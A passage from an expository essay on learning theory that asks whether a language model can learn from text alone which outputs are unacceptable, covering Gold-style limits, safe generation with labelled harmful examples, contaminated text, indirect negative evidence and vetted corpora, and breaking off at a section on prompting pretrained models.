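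This standard is too lenient for alignment. In the running example, a learner that lists every number meets it because it makes at most one mistake, even though that mistake is producing the one forbidden output.

### Mode collapse and useful assistants

Machine learning researchers already knew a practical version of this problem, called "mode collapse". Generative adversarial networks, an older type of generative model, often produced only a few of the kinds of data in their training set. *On the Limits of Language Generation*, an earlier paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, gives the extreme case of a language model that never hallucinates but is useless because it only outputs "I am a language model".

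The formal definition of generation requires outputs to be new, which rules out that model but allows others that are hardly better. Suppose that polite refusals are acceptable under every candidate and that there are infinitely many ways to word them. A learner that knows this can generate successfully without reading any text, by refusing everything in new words each time. Success at generation is therefore weak evidence that a model would be a helpful assistant. A useful assistant has to answer difficult medical questions as well as easy ones, but a cautious learner has most reason to stay silent near the boundary of K.

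Prompts partly limit this retreat. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version with prompts, each output must begin with a string that the adversary supplies, and generation is still possible if every candidate contains arbitrarily long continuations of every prompt. The learner can no longer choose its subject, but it can still give a narrow range of answers on the one it is given.

Prompts also make it harder to know when the learner has seen enough. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, every string beginning with "a" is acceptable, while strings beginning with "b" must have odd length under one candidate and even length under the other. The learner can only guess how to continue the prompt "b", however many strings beginning with "a" it has seen. A real assistant faces a similar problem when users ask about something its training text barely covers.

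*On the Limits of Language Generation* also shows that the conflict between validity and breadth applies to models that write one token at a time, as current language models do. No such model can be guaranteed to achieve exact breadth on a collection that violates Angluin's condition. If the learner also receives examples labelled as unacceptable, breadth becomes possible for every countable collection. So labels can be valuable even when a learner could avoid unacceptable text without them, because they let it produce more of the acceptable text.

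### How long the errors last

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem guarantees that errors will eventually stop, but not by when. In the running example, if 7 is forbidden and the adversary withholds 1, their algorithm may treat 1 as the suspicious number and output 7. Such errors can continue until 1 appears.

Charikar and Pabbaraju found an algorithm that prevents such delays. It goes through the first t candidates that fit the examples and keeps a running intersection, which is the set of outputs accepted by every candidate included so far. It skips any candidate that would make this set finite, then outputs an unseen member of the final set. The number of different examples it needs depends on K and the list of candidates, but not on the order of the examples.

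For the running example, their formula gives n + 1 different examples when n is the forbidden number. This isn't a usable deadline, because nobody knows n, and n may be enormous. If we number all strings of the 26 letters from shortest to longest, a string of 100 letters has a number above 10¹⁴⁰.

The algorithm also needs information about whether sets have infinitely many members in common. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that no algorithm can give the same kind of guarantee for every pair of candidates if it can only check whether individual outputs belong to each candidate.

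When the list of candidates is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough for any K on the list. That number depends on how much the candidates overlap. Suppose two candidates share exactly a million outputs. The adversary can show all of those first, and the examples then fit both candidates. Any new output can belong to at most one of them, so the learner has to guess. After one more example, it knows which candidate is K.

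Arenas and colleagues show how large these overlaps can be. For regular languages, the number of examples needed can grow doubly exponentially with the number of candidates. For four candidate languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a ten-state machine, their upper bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ examples. They also construct families of languages for which growth of this kind is unavoidable. Even for a class of simple patterns that a learner can identify in the limit, the number can grow exponentially.

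For context-free languages, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number of examples from the candidates' grammars, even when there are only two candidates. The proof converts any computer program into two grammars whose languages share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program halts after t steps. Such an algorithm could therefore be used to determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

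These are worst cases, and learning can be easier when examples are drawn at random. *On the Limits of Language Generation* proves that, in that setting, the probability that a suitable learner can still produce something unacceptable falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. But the rate depends on the unknown distribution the examples come from, so the result still doesn't establish in advance how many examples are enough.

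A learner may make few mistakes even if the last one comes late. With the two candidates that share a million outputs, a learner that sticks to the shared outputs while any remain makes at most one mistake, though it may come after a million examples. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) prove in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that with N candidates, a learner can limit its mistakes to log₂ N, rounded down, which is 19 for a million candidates.

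Their learner gives each candidate a weight, scores each unseen item by the total weight of the candidates that contain it, and outputs the item with the highest score. When the next example arrives, the learner discards every candidate that doesn't contain the example and doubles the weight of any remaining candidate that doesn't contain the learner's output. If that output was a mistake, K's weight doubles, without the learner having to detect the mistake. The total weight of all candidates never increases, because the example was also a possible output and its score was no higher than that of the item the learner chose. K's weight can therefore double only a limited number of times.

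For an infinite list of candidates, Kleinberg and colleagues obtain a bound of about 3 log₂ i mistakes when K is the i-th candidate. If K is the millionth, the learner makes at most 60. They also show that keeping mistakes this few can delay the last one. For some collections, any learner that stops making mistakes about as early as Charikar and Pabbaraju's makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to i.

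These numbers are surprisingly good, but they apply only when the learner produces one output for each new example. A deployed chatbot may produce millions of outputs between updates, and without new examples it could repeat the same kind of mistake in many of them. Even one mistake is too many if the output is dangerous enough. In the running example, always choosing a larger number leads to at most one mistake, but no learner can be guaranteed to make none, because the first new number it outputs might be the forbidden one.

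### The premise about the text

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof also requires every string in the text to be acceptable. The algorithm permanently discards any candidate that lacks one of the examples, so a single unacceptable string eliminates K. In the even-length example, suppose that only even-length strings are acceptable, but one odd-length string gets into the text by mistake. "All strings" is then the only candidate left, so the learner will keep producing odd-length strings no matter how much acceptable text follows.

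## When human text itself contains what must be avoided

Real training text includes threats, scams and instructions for making weapons, so not everything a model reads is acceptable. Let T be everything people write and H the set of harmful outputs. The acceptable set K is then T∖H, everything in T that is not in H.

### Mixed text without labels

Suppose a learner reads an unlabeled stream that eventually includes every member of T, and must determine whether all of T is acceptable or only T∖H. The stream is the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell them apart, however long it reads.

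This is worse than Gold's problem. In Gold's setting, K is exactly the set of items that appear in the complete infinite text, so the learner fails only because it never sees more than a finite part. With mixed text, even the whole infinite stream would not be enough to determine K. This failure can occur with just two candidates for K, whereas a learner can identify K from clean text whenever the number of candidates is finite.

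The learner could succeed if its candidates linked each possible T to a single H. But then it would know in advance which human writing is harmful, and that is what it was supposed to learn.

A single wrong example in the text can stop a learner from identifying what to avoid. When exactly one number is forbidden, a learner can identify it from clean text, but Li and colleagues point out that this is no longer possible if the text may include one wrong example. The text can then list every number, and any of them could be the wrong one.

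A learner handles errors much better when given their pairs of items, exactly one of which is acceptable. Every correct pair includes the forbidden number, so only false pairs leave it out. For each number, the learner counts the pairs that leave it out. Only the forbidden number's count stops rising, so the learner can find it despite any finite number of false pairs.

A learner can sometimes generate acceptable text after seeing mixed text. If the only candidates for K are T and T∖H, it can produce members of T∖H, which are acceptable either way. But *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) notes that an adversary can alternate between members of two sets with no members in common. If K is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, and people write both, every output is wrong under one of the two candidates.

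### Labelled examples of harm

Anastasopoulos and colleagues give the learner more help. The learner has one list of candidates for T and another for H, and the adversary picks a set from each. Each example has a label showing whether it came from T or H, and every member of each set eventually appears with that set's label. A string in both sets therefore appears with both labels, perhaps far apart. For example, a scam email might appear first as human writing and a million steps later as a harmful example.

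In safe identification, the learner must name the set T∖H in the limit. In safe generation, it must produce new members of T∖H in the limit. If T∖H is empty or finite, it must eventually output ⊥, a symbol meaning that nothing safe is left to say.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that safe identification is impossible in general, using an example in which the outputs are the integers and people write all of them. The even numbers from 0 upwards are harmful and the positive odd numbers are safe, so only the negative numbers are in doubt. Either none of these is harmful, all of them are, or only those from −1 down to some −a are.

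1. The adversary first shows all the integers as human writing and only the even numbers from 0 upwards as harmful. If this continues forever, all the negative numbers are safe, so the learner must eventually say so.
2. As soon as it does, the adversary shows −1 with the harmful label. The learner must now eventually answer that the negative numbers from −2 downwards are safe.
3. When it gives that answer, the adversary shows −2 as harmful, and so on.

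If the learner ever fails to give the expected answer, the adversary stays at that stage, and the learner is wrong forever. Otherwise every negative number eventually turns out to be harmful, so the safe set is just the positive odd numbers, and the learner has given infinitely many wrong answers. This reverses the withholding argument, in which the adversary holds back an acceptable output until the learner declares it forbidden. Here the adversary holds back the label "harmful" until the learner declares the output safe.

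### What the labels leave out

A fully labelled stream lets a learner identify any countable collection, but these labels do not, because the label for T shows only that somebody wrote the string. The string may still turn up in H later, and nothing ever confirms that it is safe. In effect, the learner has one positive-only text for T and another for H, so it faces Gold's problem with each.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues give a different explanation. They say the learner does not see every negative example, because some strings may belong to neither T∖H nor H. Such strings can exist, but the paper's proof does not need them. In the integer example, people write every integer, so each one is either safe or in H.

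The harmful examples do help, because they eventually contradict a learner that is too permissive, which acceptable text alone never does. But they never contradict a learner that is too strict. If only −1 and −2 are harmful and the learner believes that all negative numbers are, no harmful example will show that it is wrong.

A developer who only wants to know whether a model can produce anything in H can therefore still use the simple detector for labelled streams, because it relies only on the outputs marked unacceptable.

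To identify T∖H exactly, a learner would need confirmation that particular strings are safe. It could get this by asking whether a given string is acceptable. *Language Generation in the Limit*, Bai and colleagues' paper on noise and feedback, proves that unlimited questions of this kind are enough to identify any countable collection.

### Is safe generation easier?

In the integer example, a learner can generate safely by producing only positive odd numbers. Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that some countable collections of infinite sets do not allow safe generation, because it is at least as hard as ordinary identification. Without harmful content, generation is possible for every such collection.

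The argument assumes, for contradiction, that a safe generator works for every pair of lists. A learner trying to identify a set from acceptable examples could then use this generator to compare candidate sets. To test whether candidate A lies inside candidate B, the learner presents members of A as human writing and members of B as harmful, then requests a safe output. If A lies inside B, no safe output exists. If infinitely many members of A lie outside B, the generator eventually produces one, and the learner can check that it belongs to A and not to B. The learner then sorts the candidates that fit its examples, putting smaller sets before the larger sets that contain them, and guesses the first. Acceptable examples can never rule out larger candidates that contain the correct set, but these now come after it. The learner could therefore identify every collection, which Gold proved impossible.

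The last step of the proof assumes that all the wrong smaller candidates have dropped out by some finite time, but there can be infinitely many of them. This gap shows up in the example where at most one output is forbidden. There, every Lₙ is already known to lie inside L₀, so the generator would add no information about how the candidates are nested. If nothing is forbidden, the learner still fails, by the withholding argument.

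The conclusion is still correct, and a more direct argument proves it. Suppose that, for some n, people write the numbers −1 to −n and all the positive numbers. The harmful outputs are the positive even numbers and every number from 1 to n, so the safe outputs are −1 to −n and the odd numbers above n. In the one other possible case, people write every negative and every positive number, and all the positive numbers are harmful, so the negative numbers are safe.

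The adversary starts with n = 1 and shows −1. The only new safe outputs are now the odd numbers above 1, so the learner must eventually produce one of them, say 9. The adversary then raises n to 9, which makes 9 harmful, shows −2 to −9, and waits for the learner to produce an odd number above 9. Meanwhile, it works through the other examples it must show. If the learner stops producing safe outputs at some stage, the adversary keeps n fixed and the learner fails. Otherwise n grows forever, so all the positive numbers are harmful, and the learner has produced them infinitely often even though infinitely many safe negative numbers were available.

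Infinitely many safe outputs remain at every stage of this argument and at the end of it, so ⊥ is never the right answer. The difficulty therefore does not depend on having to recognise when nothing safe is left. Anastasopoulos and colleagues make the same claim about their own proof, which is for a relaxed version of the task where the learner may output anything when safe generation is impossible.

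### When safe generation is possible

The problem is solvable, for example, when every candidate for T has infinitely many members outside every candidate for H. From the candidates that fit the evidence, the learner uses a small one for T and a large one for H. Eventually the first lies inside the real T and the second contains all of the real H, so anything in the first but not in the second is safe. The condition guarantees infinitely many such outputs. It fails in the example above, because the lists also allow T to contain only the negative numbers from −1 to −n while all the positive numbers are harmful, which leaves just n safe outputs.

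This condition is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Endlessly reworded refusals would satisfy it if they belong to every candidate for T and to no candidate for H. As with ordinary generation, success may then be of little use to users.

Safe generation is also possible when people write only finitely many harmful strings, even if H itself is infinite. The learner can ignore the harmful labels and generate from T in the usual way. After some finite time, every harmful string that people write has appeared in the stream, and the learner cannot output any of them because its outputs must be new. A chatbot that sometimes repeats its training text would lack this protection and would need the labels to avoid repeating harmful strings.

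In the remaining case, the learner can identify both T and H from their examples and has an oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether any members of one set lie outside another. Neither identification nor the oracle is enough alone, according to Anastasopoulos and colleagues. Without the oracle, even a learner that knows T and H exactly may be unable to compute whether any safe outputs remain, because no program can decide this for every pair of sets. If the learner cannot identify the sets, the adversary can keep suggesting that there are infinitely many safe outputs while moving towards a pair that has none.

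Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that a learner can avoid harm when it is defined narrowly, but that very broad definitions can make the task intractable. Their example of an easy H is the set of all strings containing the word "bomb". A learner can avoid those strings, but it would lose most of the history of the Second World War and still allow a scam email. The definitions that are easy to work with may not be the ones people want.

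### Treating harmful text as noise

Another approach treats harmful strings as errors in a text of otherwise acceptable strings. The learner gets no labels and has to generate acceptable strings despite the errors. In the even-length example, a single odd-length string misled Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, but this weakness is easy to fix.

Mehrotra and colleagues repair it by adding to the list of candidates every set that differs from an original candidate by finitely many strings. The longer list is still countable, so the original algorithm works on it. One of the new candidates is "all even-length strings, plus the odd-length string that got in by mistake", and the text is a perfect text for that set. The learner eventually produces new members of that set, which all have even length because the one exception has already appeared.

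Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, report that Raman and Raman showed every countable collection can still be generated from text with any finite number of wrong strings. Bai and colleagues, however, found uncountable collections that a learner can generate from clean text but not from text with one wrong string. For every number i, they also found a collection that tolerates i wrong strings but not i + 1. Li and Zhang study a stricter standard, under which the time a learner needs must not depend on the order of the examples. Under that standard, one wrong string can make generation impossible, but any collection that tolerates one tolerates any finite number.

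A finite number of errors is too few to represent harmful writing, since people keep producing it. In the version of their paper published at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Mehrotra and colleagues allow infinitely many errors and show that generation is possible for all countable collections if and only if the share of bad examples tends to zero. For any percentage above zero, however small, the share of bad examples among the first n must eventually fall below it and stay there. If bad examples came at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, they would never stop, but they would make up only 1% of the first 10,000 examples and 0.1% of the first million. The adversary may choose which bad strings to insert and may also leave out infinitely many acceptable ones.

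The learner can no longer discard a candidate just because one example contradicts it, or because its share of contradicting examples is currently too high, since that share may fall again. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore give each candidate a priority and lower it every time the candidate fails a check on its share of contradicting examples. The correct candidate fails only finitely many times, while candidates that don't fit the text in the long run keep failing and move down the list. The learner then looks for outputs that the top candidates have in common.

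If the share of bad examples settles at a constant level instead, then however low that level is, there are finite collections of candidate rules for which no learner can be sure to succeed. Suppose that up to 1% of the text may be bad, and consider 101 candidate rules, each of which forbids the numbers that leave a different remainder when divided by 101 and allows all the others. If the text lists every number in order, about one example in 101 is bad under each rule, which is just under 1%. The text therefore fits all 101 rules equally well, and every number the learner could produce breaks one of them. Over an infinite run, the learner must break at least one rule infinitely often, and that rule may be the correct one. Mehrotra and colleagues show that a share c is harmless for collections of at most 1/c candidates, so at 1% a learner can handle up to 100.

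Breadth is harder to preserve under contamination. Mehrotra and colleagues study dense generation, in which the learner must cover a positive fraction of K, and prove that it is possible for all countable collections if and only if the amount of contamination is finite. This limit arises partly because the adversary can choose the order of the examples. If hard examples cannot come too long before easy ones, dense generation is possible as long as the share of contaminated examples tends to zero. They suggest that this may be one reason why training language models on easier material first helps.

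The positive results probably do not apply to harmful writing, because there is no obvious reason for its share of a corpus to tend to zero as the corpus grows. A corpus ten times as large, collected in the same way, should contain about ten times as many scams. Filtering the training data can lower the share, but a filter that misses a fixed fraction of the harmful text still leaves a constant share.

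Harmful writing is also more regular than random error. A misprint rarely recurs in the same form across many documents, which gives a model that learns patterns some basis for treating it as a mistake. But scam emails follow conventions, just as cover letters do, and learning either set of conventions helps a model predict text.

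## Whether text carries indirect evidence of what is unacceptable

The adversary in the withholding argument can keep an acceptable output out of the text for any length of time, but real writers do not coordinate to withhold outputs. If acceptable outputs appear at fairly stable rates, an output that should have appeared by now and has not is probably missing because it is unacceptable. Such an absence is called indirect negative evidence.

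Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, give the example of "goed". English speakers have heard "went" countless times, so if "goed" were also correct, they would almost certainly have heard it too. Gold's setting requires the learner to succeed even in the unlikely case where "goed" is correct but first appears in the text after a billion uses of "went".

The argument comes from the dispute over how children learn grammar. Chater (2004), in *What can be learned from positive data?*, argues that if the lack of correction made grammar unlearnable, the same problem would affect anything people learn from experience. For instance, nobody has to tell people that stones can't fall upwards. They conclude that stones don't because they have never seen it happen.

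### How much silence proves

Suppose an output would make up a share p of all text if it were acceptable, and would never appear if it were forbidden. If the output is acceptable, the probability that it is missing from m independent samples is (1 − p)ᵐ, which is close to e⁻ᵖᵐ when p is small. Its absence from the samples therefore multiplies the odds that it is forbidden by 1/(1 − p)ᵐ.

In a corpus of a billion documents, an acceptable output with a frequency of one in 100 million should appear about ten times. The chance that it never appears is about 1 in 22,000, so its absence is strong evidence of a prohibition. An acceptable output with a frequency of one in ten billion will be missing about 90% of the time, so its absence is almost no evidence. A learner can therefore use absence to tell forbidden outputs from rare ones only if it knows that the output, if acceptable, would have a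 frequency well above 1/m, where m is the number of documents. It cannot estimate that frequency by counting, because the count is zero whether the output is forbidden or just rare.

For individual texts, p is almost always far too small. Most acceptable hundred-word paragraphs have never been written, so the absence of one is no evidence that it is unacceptable. The learner has to reason about kinds of output instead, and a kind can be missing for many reasons. A corpus might contain no instructions for making a particular nerve agent and no sonnets about Portuguese tax law. Perhaps the few people who know how to make the nerve agent keep quiet because publishing would be wrong, while nobody has thought of writing the sonnets, but the learner sees only that both are missing.

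### When the learner knows the frequencies

Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, based a learning procedure on this kind of evidence. The learner chooses among stochastic grammars, which specify how often each string occurs as well as which strings are possible. It has a full list of these grammars and a prior probability for each, and its examples are independent draws from one of them. After each example, the learner multiplies each grammar's prior by the probability of all the examples so far under that grammar, and guesses the grammar with the largest product.

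One of Horning's examples shows how this deals with a candidate that is too permissive. The sample consists of ten strings of the letters a and b, such as "baa" and "abba", and every string happens to contain an even number of a's. One candidate allows all strings. Another allows only strings with an even number of a's. No example could ever contradict the permissive grammar, and it starts with an advantage of 256 to 1 because it is simpler. But it has to spread its probability over four options at every letter, while the stricter grammar has only three. Each letter in the sample is therefore 4/3 times as probable under the stricter grammar. Over 32 letters this comes to a factor of almost 10,000, which makes the stricter grammar about 39 times as probable overall. (Horning rounds the logarithms and gets 44.)

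Horning proves that the probability of a wrong guess falls to zero as the sample grows, although misleading sequences still exist. A poor choice of priors slows learning but doesn't prevent it, as long as every grammar has a nonzero prior probability.

He called the assumption that examples are independent draws from a fixed source "the really strong condition". He thought it almost certainly held for photographs of particle tracks, one of his intended applications, and did not hold at all for some others. He added that the examples need not be independent as long as their relative frequencies settle down properly. But inferring prohibitions depends just as much on what the candidates specify. In the example with at most one forbidden number, the candidate "nothing is forbidden" would have to specify how often 7 appears. The learner could then work out how much the absence of 7 counts as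 evidence.

Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, require only that the learner can compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each candidate language. A simple rule for the forbidden-number example shows why a lower bound can be enough.

Suppose the learner knows that each number n, if acceptable, makes up at least a share bₙ of the text. It gives each n a deadline of about 0.69n/bₙ samples, which is long enough that an acceptable n has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ of not appearing in time. The learner then declares forbidden the smallest number that has passed its deadline without appearing, or declares that nothing is forbidden if there is no such number. The probabilities of acceptable numbers missing their deadlines are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to at most 1. Because this sum is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a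 standard result in probability theory, implies that with probability one only finitely many acceptable numbers miss their deadlines. Each of those appears later, which rules it out. If 7 is forbidden, it never appears, so the learner eventually settles on 7.

The withholding argument showed that this is impossible when an adversary controls the order. But the deadlines can be very late. If bₙ is 2⁻ⁿ, the deadline is about 620 samples for 7 and about 10³² for 100.

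Kapur and Bilardi's scheme also works under other assumptions, such as a known order of probabilities. Suppose the learner knows that a smaller number is always at least as common as a larger one, unless the smaller one is forbidden. If 8 has appeared a thousand times and 7 never has, 7 is almost certainly forbidden. The learner doesn't need to be told how common 7 should be, because it can use the observed frequency of 8. Similarly, Chater and Vitányi explain that English verbs typically have a single past tense, so hearing "went" repeatedly is evidence against "goed". This is only a tendency, since American English has both "dived" and "dove".

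### When the learner does not know the frequencies

Without such knowledge, random text helps much less. The standard setting goes back to a 1988 report by Dana Angluin, "Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples", and *On the Limits of Language Generation* adopts it. The examples are independent draws from a distribution that gives every member of K positive probability and everything else none. The learner knows nothing more about the distribution and must succeed for every such distribution. Kapur and Bilardi, in *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input*, call this kind of learning "distribution-free".

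The withholding argument survives in this setting, because an adversary that can no longer choose the order can choose the distribution instead. In the forbidden-number example, it can proceed as follows:

1. It starts with a distribution in which every number except 1 occurs. Since 1 is forbidden, a successful learner must eventually be likely to say so. Suppose that after 10,000 samples it declares 1 forbidden with a probability of 90%.
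2. The adversary finds a number so rare that 10,000 samples will almost certainly not include it, say 812, and transfers all of its probability to 1. Now 1 is acceptable but very rare, and 812 is forbidden. The first 10,000 samples will almost certainly look just as they did before, so the learner is still about 90% likely to declare 1 forbidden, which is now a mistake.
3. The learner must also become likely to declare 812 forbidden, perhaps after ten million samples. The adversary then finds a still rarer number, transfers its probability to 812, and so on.

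If the adversary makes each transfer small enough, the distributions approach a final one in which every number occurs, so nothing is forbidden. Yet at every stage the learner has a nearly 90% chance of declaring some number forbidden. It therefore has at least roughly that chance of raising infinitely many false alarms.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* proves that the conflict between validity and breadth persists in this setting too. An output's absence from the text is therefore informative when we already know how often acceptable outputs occur, and randomness alone does not provide that knowledge.

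### Learning the frequencies by predicting text

A learner might learn the frequencies along with everything else. Chater and Vitányi study an ideal learner that does this, assuming only that some computer program, with coin flips as input, produces the text. The learner considers every possible program and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so simpler explanations count for more. It then predicts the next word from the programs that fit the text so far.

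Their central result builds on a theorem that Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the real source μ (this K is unrelated to the acceptable set). Over an infinite text, the learner's expected squared prediction errors add up to at most about 0.35 K(μ). Since the total is finite, the typical error must shrink towards zero.

Chater and Vitányi derive a similar bound for overgeneralisation, the probability that the learner gives to words that could not come next. Suppose that at some point this probability is Δ. The learner then has less probability left for the words that can come next, which costs it at least 1.44Δ bits if it uses its predictions to compress the text. But the real source is among the programs it considers, with a weight of 2 to the power −K(μ), so its expected total loss cannot exceed K(μ) bits. The probability that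 it misplaces therefore adds up to at most 0.69 K(μ). (The paper states a looser bound, 1.44 K(μ).)

So a learner can recover from being too permissive without seeing any labels. In the forbidden-number example, it would give 7 less and less probability as the text continued without a 7. This doesn't contradict the withholding argument, because the learner never has to declare whether 7 is forbidden. Chater and Vitányi point out that Gold's standard is much stricter than theirs. Their learner may differ from its teachers on infinitely many sentences, as long as it matches them on almost all the sentences that anyone is at all likely to say.

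That standard is sensible for a child learning English but poorly suited to alignment, partly because the bound weights each error by how often its context occurs in the text. Chater and Vitányi say that disagreement about cases that never arise in practice does not matter. But a chatbot's users can write prompts that no author in the corpus would have produced, and some do so deliberately.

Training on text also only weakly discourages rare errors. A model that gives a probability of one in ten billion to a forbidden kind of document loses about 0.00000000014 bits of compression per document, which is too little for any measurement of its performance to detect. If people then use the model to write a billion documents a day, it will produce a forbidden one about every ten days.

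The bound also does not determine when the errors will stop. If the shortest description of the source of human writing were a billion bits long, a learner that guessed every next word could make up to 690 million impossible guesses without exceeding the bound. The ideal learner is uncomputable, so no machine could run it exactly. Chater and Vitányi stress both limits and claim only that the information is present in the text in principle.

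But the greatest difficulty is that these theorems define an error as a word the source would never produce, and Chater and Vitányi assume that the text contains no mistakes. They also prove that the learner's contributions to a conversation eventually become indistinguishable from those of the people it learned from. That is success in learning grammar, but a model indistinguishable from the people who write on the internet would write scams about as often as they do.

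### Why a model that fits its text still makes things up

A model that closely matches the frequencies in its training text can produce falsehoods even if every statement in that text is true. *On the Limits of Language Generation* credits Kalai and Vempala (2024) with a proof that calibrated language models must hallucinate. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often things occur. Kalai and Vempala's lower limit on the rate of hallucination depends on how well calibrated the model is.

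A simplified case shows why we should expect this. Suppose that text consists only of correct statements of people's birthdays, and that 20% of the statements in any new text concern people the model has never read about. To match the text, about 20% of the model's output must also be about people it hasn't read about. It can't tell which of 365 dates is right for any of them, so nearly all of those statements will be false. If the model doesn't guess, it avoids these mistakes, but its output no longer resembles the text, which contains many such statements.

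A model cannot infer that a birthday is false from its absence in the training text, because true birthdays that are rarely mentioned can be absent too. The Good–Turing estimate, a familiar rule of thumb in statistics, can be used to estimate how often this problem arises. It says that the share of new text made up of unseen statements is roughly the share of the training text made up of statements that occur exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text occur only once, then about a fifth of those in new text will be ones the model has not seen.

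Birthdays are an extreme case because they follow no pattern. Many prohibitions follow patterns, and a model that has learned the pattern can judge outputs it has never seen. Arbitrary prohibitions, such as those that depend on which of two similar drug combinations is lethal, are more like birthdays.

### When people write down what is wrong

Text also contains explicit judgments of what is unacceptable, in laws, corrections, reviews and moral arguments. Children can receive similar evidence when they learn to speak. A parent who answers "he goed home" with "yes, he went home" comes close to labeling the child's sentence as wrong. Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence children receive. Flammarion and colleagues cite Marcus (1993) for the case that children learn from positive examples alone, and Chouinard and Clark (2003) for the case that parents do provide negative ones.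 A language model does read corrections, but during pretraining they are corrections of other people's mistakes rather than its own.

A single written verdict, such as "Never help anyone make a nerve agent", can cover an unlimited number of outputs, including some so rare that nobody would notice their absence from the text. As with the earlier sentences of the form "n is forbidden", such verdicts can be enough if the text states every prohibition and never states a false one. A text with true verdicts on every output would amount to a labelled stream.

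To use a verdict in this way, the learner must know which outputs it applies to. For example, it must know whether the rule about nerve agents covers answering a chemistry student who asks why these compounds are toxic. People also write rules mostly for other people. A patient can truthfully write "I had this operation myself and recovered in a week," so people rarely condemn the sentence, but it would be a lie from a chatbot.

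The learner must also know whether the verdict is true, and text provides very little evidence of that. Suppose 100 people independently state whether an output is acceptable. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 97% of the time. The learner cannot tell these situations apart, however many statements it sees, because a forbidden output discussed by people who are right 60% of the time produces the same statements as an acceptable output discussed by people who are right 40% of the time. Zhao puts problems like this, where rival hypotheses lead to identical observations, at the bottom of a five-level scale of learnability and calls them "unobservable".

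A model learning from text has to start with the assumption that writers are right more often than not. This seems reasonable, and on most everyday matters they surely are, but the assumption sometimes fails. Physicians recommended bloodletting for centuries, and a model trained only on their books would have found broad agreement in favor of it. Writers also copy one another, so a hundred statements of the same claim may contain little more evidence than one.

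Insincere statements also make it harder to infer from text what people find unacceptable. Villains in novels defend murder, satirists recommend what they despise, and con artists warn their victims about con artists. A capable model can learn to recognise much of this, since other people write about which works are satire. But those remarks are also part of the text, so the model has to decide whether to believe them too.

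Contradictory verdicts are less of a problem for a learner that only has to predict text. It can learn that pacifists condemn war in their pamphlets and armies praise it in recruiting posters, and predict both accurately without working out which is right. A model may therefore be able to describe any human prohibition on request without having learned which ones apply to its own outputs.

If the learner knew the right verdicts for a small sample of the disputed outputs, it could measure how often each group of writers was right and decide how much to trust each group on the rest. This assumes that each group is as reliable on the rest as on the sample. The learner would also have to get those verdicts from a source other than the disputed statements.

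### A vetted collection beside an unsorted one

Developers often have a small collection of text that they consider good and a much larger one that they have not sorted. Statisticians call using both "learning from positive and unlabelled examples", because the examples in the first are known to be acceptable and those in the second may or may not be. The two collections together provide better evidence than either alone, since an output's absence from the vetted text is more informative if the output is common in the unsorted text.

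Suppose a fraction π of the unsorted text is acceptable, and the vetted collection is a random sample of the acceptable part. An acceptable output that makes up a share g of the unsorted text should then make up a share g/π of the vetted text, while an unacceptable output should never appear there. The learner can work out π by taking any output that is common in both collections and comparing its frequency in each.

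Suppose 90% of the unsorted text is acceptable and a certain kind of message makes up one document in 10,000. If such messages are acceptable, they should make up one in 9,000 of the vetted documents, and the chance that a vetted collection of 100,000 documents contains none is about 1 in 67,000. So if the collection does contain none, the learner can be fairly sure that these messages are unacceptable, even though it has seen no examples labelled as bad.

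All of this depends on how the vetted documents were chosen. An editor who likes encyclopaedias and dislikes forums will leave out slang, profanity and blunt advice between drug users about avoiding an overdose. The learner would conclude that all of these are forbidden, although the overdose advice may save lives. It is enough for every acceptable kind of output to have a known minimum chance of being chosen, even if the selection isn't perfectly random. Kapur and Bilardi's learner needs the same sort of lower bound. But the learner still gains no evidence about outputs that appear in neither collection, which include most of the new things that people might ask an AI system to produce.

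Learning from the vetted collection is also not learning from text alone, because somebody has judged every document in it acceptable. Those judgements are labels, although they are all positive.

### Which assumptions a learner could check

The learner can test some of these assumptions against the text. It can check whether frequencies are stable by comparing estimates from two halves of a corpus. It can count past-tense forms to check whether verbs usually have only one. It can also detect when writers disagree, or when a factual claim conflicts with other records.

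A learner cannot test the assumptions that matter most for prohibitions. Suppose a corpus lacks some kind of output. That output may be forbidden, or it may be acceptable but so rare that 99% of corpora of that size would lack it. Its absence therefore gives the learner almost no evidence for either explanation. A larger corpus would settle this case but leave the same doubt about outputs a hundred times rarer. Testing the model on fresh text from the same source has the same weakness, since that text will usually lack the output too.

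The same problem arises in judging whether written verdicts are reliable and why vetted documents were selected. A corpus is equally consistent with trustworthy writers and one set of prohibitions or with untrustworthy writers and the opposite set. If a vetted collection lacks blunt advice about drugs, the editor may have judged such advice harmful or found it distasteful.

Text alone would therefore be enough for a learner that already knew how often acceptable outputs of each kind should occur, or which writers to believe on which questions. Nobody gives a language model this knowledge explicitly, but its network and training method make it tend to generalise in some ways rather than others. This tendency serves the same function as Horning's priors and Chater and Vitányi's preference for short programs. It may be well suited to learning human prohibitions, but no theorem shows that it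 is, and the way to find out is to train models on text and test what they do.

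## How far training on text alone has got in experiments

No experiment gives a model the clean stream of acceptable text that the theorems describe. The closest experiments use models that never get feedback on their own outputs. Researchers have tried to make these models behave well by prompting them, fine-tuning them on good answers, and changing their pretraining data. Each method still used human judgements about what is acceptable, but at a different point.

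### Prompting a model that has only been pretrained

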